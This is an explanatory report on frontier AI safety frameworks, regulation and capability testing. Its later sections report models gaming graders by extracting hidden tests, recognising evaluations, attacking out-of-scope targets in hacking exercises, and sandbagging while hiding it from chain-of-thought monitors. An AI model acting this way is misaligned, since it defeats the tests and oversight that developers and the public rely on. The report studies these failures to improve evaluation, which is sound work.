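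California's act gives the published frameworks some legal force, since the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a company that does not follow its own framework. But the act sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose when a company releases it. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by publishing a cautious framework than a vague one. This gives companies a reason to be vague, although outsiders can notice the vagueness because the frameworks must be published.

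OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it, not the Preparedness Framework, is the company's framework under the Californian act. It describes the same "Critical" cyber ability in almost identical words, as the third of three tiers, but it includes neither the promise to halt development nor the clause about rivals. Instead, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce the risk enough. OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices, so a court might consider both. On a plain reading, though, the promise to halt development is probably still voluntary.

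In other respects the legal document covers more, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but fall well below the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands killed or gravely injured.

The European rules also led OpenAI to bring back a risk close to the persuasion category it had dropped. OpenAI's Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. Its tiers for loss of control are more developed. A model reaches the second tier if it can reliably avoid detection across many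 kinds of test, including detection by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also describes these tiers as exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

The European Union comes closest to setting a standard. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI says it will document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. It also says it will consider every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and will write a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the code. The European Commission can challenge a poor justification, so a signatory cannot choose any level of risk it likes. But neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical limit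 on risk like aviation's one failure in a billion flight-hours.

Both sets of rules still let a company rewrite its plan. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI will review the document at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. Having to explain changes publicly makes it harder for a company to abandon a commitment unnoticed, but it can still do so openly, as Anthropic did in February.

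New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois also requires an audit. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company ran the tests and applied the safeguards it described, which readers of a published summary can't do. But an audit would raise the level of safety only if the auditor could also judge whether the plan was good enough, because a company with an undemanding plan could easily pass an audit of its compliance.

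The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on auditors, but no law backs them and nobody can enforce the accord in court. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it.

OpenAI has presented the agreements it signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as fulfilling the accord. Staff from the four organisations will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will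 work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The team can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

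## How do testers find out what a model can do?

Testers use four main methods: question sets that a computer can mark, long tasks that the model carries out with tools, probing by experts, and controlled trials that compare people working with and without the model. Question sets are the cheapest and least realistic, while controlled trials cost the most and come closest to measuring the harm a company is worried about. Companies therefore run the cheap tests on many models and save the expensive ones for models that may be near a threshold.

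### The four methods

Testers can give every model the same set of questions, called a benchmark, so that a company can quickly compare a new model with older ones. OpenAI's questions about faulty laboratory protocols are an example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends wording each question in several ways, since a model's answer can depend on the phrasing. It also recommends replacing a benchmark once it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. A high score is evidence that a model has knowledge, but much weaker evidence that it can use that knowledge over a long piece of work or that an untrained person could follow its advice.

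For a long task, testers give the model a goal, some tools and a budget. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results, and the model continues until it finishes or the budget runs out. This tests planning and recovery from mistakes, which a question set mostly doesn't test. But testers need to know whether the model succeeded, so they tend to choose tasks whose answers a computer can check.

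In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists spend hours testing the model. They can follow up a half-correct answer and judge whether a mistake would matter in practice. Their opinions are harder to compare across models than test scores are.

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly give some people access to the model and withhold it from others, then compare how well the two groups do. The difference directly measures uplift, and it reflects the effects of anything people misunderstand or fail to ask. Such a trial can take months.

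The Forum describes how a company might start with simple tests and move to more demanding ones. If a new model consistently scores below one the company already considers safe without safeguards, that comparison may be enough. If not, testers look at bottlenecks, the skills that experts think stop most attackers, such as hands-on laboratory work. If the model seems to remove every bottleneck they have identified, they simulate a large part of the attack and compare how people perform with and without the model. Companies often run several of these assessments at once. The comparison with an older model is the weakest, because a model can be less able overall and still be better in the one narrow area that matters.

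### Getting the model's best performance

Refusals, the wrong tools or a small budget can hide an ability, so OpenAI tells its testers to approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get the model to do. They use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may require training a separate variant, and run it at its highest settings with the best scaffold available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also train the model further, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same.

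METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine for one kind of test. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, kept separate so that they can't tune the scaffold to the tasks that count. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Staff also check whether the model had enough budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

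A low limit on the number of tokens, or word fragments, a model can use in a test is reasonable for tracking a trend but unsuitable for showing that a model is harmless. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this limit makes models from different years comparable but understates what the newest ones can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail.

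OpenAI accepts that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to reassess as techniques improve. If a model seems to be sandbagging, testers following OpenAI's framework either find a method that overcomes it or use a cautiously high estimate of what the model would have scored.

### From scores to a judgement

OpenAI gives each of its automated tests an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests a model may have reached "High" or "Critical" capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can then conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies with people, or tests by outside organisations.

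The group weighs all the evidence, including how well each test was designed, and does not have to call the model "High" even if a score is above an indicative threshold. If the model stays below the indicative thresholds, however, the group may stop there and recommend nothing further. An indicative threshold that OpenAI sets too high could therefore end the inquiry before anyone runs the more realistic tests. Setting it too low wastes time and money, and staff may begin to discount it after a few false alarms.

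Besides new public models, OpenAI applies the same process to agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance the state of the art, and to major changes in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial comparing novices who had a model with novices who did not, a comparison missing from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours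 of training in how to use such models.

From June to August 2025, the participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that this result does not show the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

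Other results suggest that the models helped a little. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a substantial benefit, although the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%.

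The participants' behaviour gives some idea of why the effect was small. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and novices could not easily notice. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial makes nearly the right comparison for judging the harm that OpenAI's "High" threshold describes, since the group without AI had roughly the tools of 2021. But the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a whole project, and the researchers had simplified some of the steps. It was also harder in some ways, because a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, practise with the models and use newer ones. Hong and colleagues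 warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

For the three core tasks, the pooled estimate was a 1.32-fold improvement, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 8.7%, or about two more successes per hundred people. A larger trial could make this estimate more precise, but OpenAI's threshold has no figure, so someone would still have to decide whether the improvement is large enough to meet it.

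### A simulated attack on a company network

Hacking ability is easier to test in one respect, because the testing can be done entirely on computers. AISI's simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, made by Anthropic, succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

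Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a practice network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

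AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after more training. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the model's rise from three to six on the first range could be partly luck. The first completion of the second range is better evidence of a real improvement. It also means that a company can't assume a test still applies after further training.

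The range has no defenders watching the network or trying to remove the intruder, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but that the test cannot show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and its "Critical" threshold to hardened critical systems, so even a perfect score on the range would not show that a model had reached either threshold. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and incident response, which should allow a more direct comparison with those thresholds.

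Even a realistic cyber range doesn't measure whether a model's safeguards work or how many capable criminals will try to misuse it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports an argument from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate the danger, but we would also expect no catastrophe if the safeguards worked or if few capable criminals had tried.

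### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is likely to complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to put very weak and very strong models on one scale. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They drew on more than 800 timed attempts by professionals, set each task's length as the geometric mean of its successful times, and estimated the length of tasks that had no successful time. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

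Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to that decline. Their formula is equivalent to this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as t increases. If t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and the chance of success is one half. A computer tries different values of h and β and keeps the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the result.

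Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β is 1. The formula gives it an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 80% horizon is the more relevant figure for anyone who needs a model to be reliable.

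The 50% horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 (released in 2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). It doubled roughly every seven months over that period. METR (2026) later enlarged the set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. The models in the two calculations differed slightly, but much of the difference came from changing the tasks.

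The choice of tasks matters even more for a single model. In March METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online cut the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR also counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this can only raise a model's success rate, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve dropped more steeply without the odd failures on easy tasks. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction, and regards measurements above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

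Equal multiples on this scale do not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

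AISI measures hacking ability the same way. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a 2.5 million token limit, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview later completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could not put a firm upper limit on the length of task it could complete at that success rate.

METR bases time horizons on self-contained tasks with a clear measure of success, and on how long those tasks take people new to the material. A long horizon doesn't prove that a model can do any job of that length, or that it can work unsupervised for that long. On a small sample of METR's own software work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. Horizons also vary by subject, and METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100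 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

The success rate that makes a model dangerous depends on the threat. A thief who can easily try again may need the model to succeed only one time in ten, while a model sabotaging a company unnoticed may need to succeed nearly every time. Repeated attempts also help less than a model's average success rate suggests, because a model may fail the same tasks every time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, which is around its time horizon, and always failed on another third.

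METR has since added longer and messier tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review on the results. Progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

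### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Designing tests is part of AI research, so METR's new tasks are directly relevant to the third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves AI. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for this danger has two alternative conditions. One is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is several months of progress so fast that a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI calls this second condition a lagging indicator, and the company would meet it only after months of fivefold progress. Anthropic's test is a sustained twofold speed-up, so it should give an earlier warning.

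OpenAI has begun to publish how well its agents do its researchers' work. The Russian technology site ixbt.com summarised the November figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, which could make the figures too high or too low. It also surveyed 101 research staff, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep access to the agents. The staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent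 models.

These figures are far below what METR's horizons would suggest. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in March, but in November OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's own researchers gave them. The two measures define tasks and success differently, but the gap supports Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. However, a researcher who runs several agents at once can tolerate many failures. OpenAI counted 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

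A company can also check whether its models are improving faster than they used to. METR did this using Anthropic's internal data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most, but probably not all, of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold.

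Attributing the speed-up to AI is hard because a company's computing power and staff grow at the same time. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.6. Progress would then pass a twofold test only if the test counts acceleration from every cause. Estimates also depend on which models are included. According to thezvi, adding recent models that Anthropic had not released raised one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders cannot repeat that calculation without the internal data, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

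OpenAI set its "Critical" threshold because faster research might produce new abilities and risks more quickly than its staff could find and control them. To know how near that point is, a company would have to measure the speed of its oversight as well as the speed of its research. Neither OpenAI's task figures nor METR's estimate measures both.

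## How much does a reassuring test result prove?

If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%. A model that succeeds 9.5% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing 30 independent attempts in a row, so the test rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. If 5,000 people each tried the task once at a success rate of 9.5%, about 475 would succeed. Testers would need about 3,000 straight failures to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000. A single genuine success is enough to show that the model can do the task.

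Small tests miss rare behaviour in the same way. AISI put OpenAI's Astra through simulated hacking exercises and looked for attacks on targets outside the exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs even when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise 30 times would have an 89% chance of seeing no attack.

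A limit calculated this way also applies only to the situation tested. OpenAI planted off-limits targets around a set of very hard hacking problems, and Astra attacked none of those targets. But in AISI's exercise, when the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. OpenAI acknowledges that its result does not prove that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

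More attempts don't help if the testers have the wrong tools or the model is holding back. What a failed test proves depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if the model had it. Call that chance d, and let p be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability. If a model without the ability never passes, then:

chance that the model has the ability after failing = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

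Suppose p is one half. If d is 0.9 and the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls to 9%. If d is 0.6, the chance is still 29%, and if d is 0.2 it is 44%, so the company has learned very little from the test. Testers rarely know d, and there are several reasons to think it is often lower than they hope.

### Abilities that testers did not draw out

A model may be able to do far more than the lower bound a test gives. Barnett and Thiergart cite an example from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a better scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A company with a 50% threshold would have cleared the model after the first test.

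In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds of published improvement (tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data) and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than twentyfold. Where an improvement required further training, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These are gains on benchmarks from 2023, and there may be less to gain with newer models because developers already train them to use tools. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible but very uncertain.

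*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some long tasks, the choice of elicitation method made much more difference than the choice of model version. If a model fails a test, the result therefore applies to the model with the particular tools, prompts and budget used.

Refusals can lower a score too. On a test of practical laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This correction is sensible because it errs on the side of caution. But it gives an upper bound only on the score in that test, and doesn't account for what a better scaffold might add.

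The best remedy for under-elicitation is to train the model further on the dangerous task. If the model still can't do the task after a determined effort to teach it, that is much stronger evidence of inability than a set of failed prompts. This training requires good examples, which people can supply for known kinds of software flaw but not for kinds that nobody has discovered yet. A model may also pick up a missing skill during a long task, so failing each part of an attack separately does not prove that it would fail the whole attack.

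### Tests that run out of difficulty

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer show which model is stronger. OpenAI gave Astra four tests related to its "High" threshold for biology, and the model exceeded the indicative threshold on three. OpenAI says that two of those three may be saturated and that it may retire them.

Once a model saturates the proxy tasks, the company can no longer use them as evidence that the model is safe. Passing them doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because it still may not be able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. But the company can no longer claim that the model lacks this ability, only that it can't rule it out.

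When a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it usually treats the model as if it had, which is called precautionary classification. OpenAI did this with Astra in biology, as it had with ChatGPT agent, and added that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. This approach works well because the company can put safeguards in place without knowing the answer. Its main drawback is that people with legitimate questions about biology get more refusals.

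Precaution has far more serious consequences at the "Critical" level, where it would trigger the promise to halt development, so OpenAI still needs tests that can show a model is *not* "Critical". It used to run three such tests in biology, but is now retiring two and adding three in which the model must predict, for example, how mutations will change a protein or a virus. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests. The claim that OpenAI can continue development now depends on tests with little track record, and on OpenAI's judgement that the difficulty of making such predictions really does hold back an expert designing a new pathogen.

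### Cheating

Some models get their score by exploiting a flaw in the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model extracted information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade its work, and in one task it found hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

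| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, fails twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester leaves those runs out. Leaving them out can remove whole tasks from the results, even though it may seem the fairest choice. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every run METR had of several of the longest tasks, and those tasks provide most of the information about a long horizon.

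None of the three figures is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to do the work honestly, in which case METR's usual method of counting cheating as failure underestimates its ability. Breaking into the marking system can also take real hacking skill, so an attempt scored as a failure on a software task may be evidence of a different dangerous ability.

METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This inference is reasonable, but it is weaker than a direct measurement and depends partly on OpenAI's own numbers.

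Testers can reduce cheating by reading the runs, fixing the flaws that allow it and stating the rules more clearly, but they can only remove the cheating they notice. METR thinks the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts both affect how often a model cheats.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may cheat because it has worked out that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and found the answer key. Recognizing a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would, which matters more for tests of how a model tends to behave.

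Models have become good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. The real records came from public sources, so they may differ from what a company's own users send. The experiment also measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider the question unprompted.

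Testers usually check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for unprompted signs that it is aware of being tested. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate of this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise at Anthropic, from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage and found that it voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because it voiced awareness so often and Apollo had so little time for testing.

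It isn't reassuring either when models rarely say that they're being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report figures from AISI for two of Anthropic's models. When AISI questioned the models after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who looked only at these unprompted mentions would think that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

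Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Yet in one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction. The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the ones it is most likely to refuse. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Knecht and others that avoids this problem by inserting or deleting remarks about being tested. It found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. But other experiments did change a model's behaviour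 by altering its internal activity or editing its reasoning.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. During AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets only because it thought they were fake. AISI is running further experiments to find out. That explanation would be only partly reassuring, because in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting against real targets.

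One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had Astra complete that turn with simulated tools. Astra still said it was being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is useful evidence of an improvement, although a model may have recognised a test without saying so.

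The test is also large enough to help estimate how common rare misbehaviour could be. The monitor flagged neither model for the most severe kind, acting as part of a broader misaligned plan. With no cases in 54,218 tasks, the upper limit on the rate is about one in 18,000 if the monitor would have caught every case, or about one in 9,000 if it would have caught only half. Both figures apply only to the sort of coding work that OpenAI's staff do.

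Another reply is to look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They used the symbol to check three kinds of method meant to read a model's internal activity. None reliably picked out the answers with the symbol, even though the model mostly recognised obvious cues such as exam-style questions. These methods may improve, but a company could not currently use them to show that a model had not recognised a test.

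### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, when a model fails a test on purpose, is the most serious problem for capability tests because it makes them least likely to detect a capability in the models a company should worry about most. Repeating the test doesn't help, because 3,000 deliberate failures are no better evidence than 30 that the model lacks the capability.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had told the model Astra to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge and software engineering, and to hide that it was doing so. The monitors missed most of these cases. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

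Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the result concerns what the model can do. OpenAI did not report that Astra had sandbagged without being told to. In the test of dangerous knowledge, when OpenAI told Astra to underperform and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to avoid detection, Astra did not try to hide what it was doing. This is some reassurance about how it is inclined to behave. However, both of the Preparedness Framework's responses to sandbagging require OpenAI to know, or at least suspect, that it is happening.

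The finding was part of a wider fall in monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's visible reasoning and actions. Astra's reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's and less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra also has much more control over what it writes there, whereas OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought even when told about a monitor. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI estimated that it could solve mathematics problems this way that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI is still investigating why control over reasoning increased, and is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning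 directly.

The decline was partial. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could also see Astra's actions caught much more of the sabotage, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long, complex reasoning inside unrelated text. That limits what the model could do unnoticed, but it helps less with sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake.

OpenAI's main answer is that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But OpenAI learned this largely from tests of behaviour, which are less convincing for a model that often recognises tests and reveals less of its reasoning. METR had anticipated this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that model's open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. METR wrote that it could become more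 concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Either better training or better concealment could explain why Astra shows fewer faults, and the published tests can't fully separate the two.

### What the replies correct

Companies have five general replies to these problems, and each corrects some errors and leaves others.

| Reply | What it helps with | What it leaves |
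|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Small samples and modest gains from later tools | Large gains and sandbagging |
| Precautionary classification | Saturated tests and ambiguous results | Abilities that nobody suspects |
| Further training | Weak prompting, refusals and some sandbagging | Abilities for which nobody has examples |
| Outside testers | The company's blind spots and its wish for a good result | Short tests, limited access and errors that all testers share |
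| Repeated tests after release | New tools and new ways of using the model | Harm in the meantime |

METR used a safety margin when it assessed GPT-5 and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automating AI research or from models replicating on their own. When METR later estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, it could treat the model as a small step within that margin. But a safety margin must be wider than the likely error. If tools added later often improve a model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, as Davidson and colleagues found, a margin equivalent to doubling the compute is too narrow.

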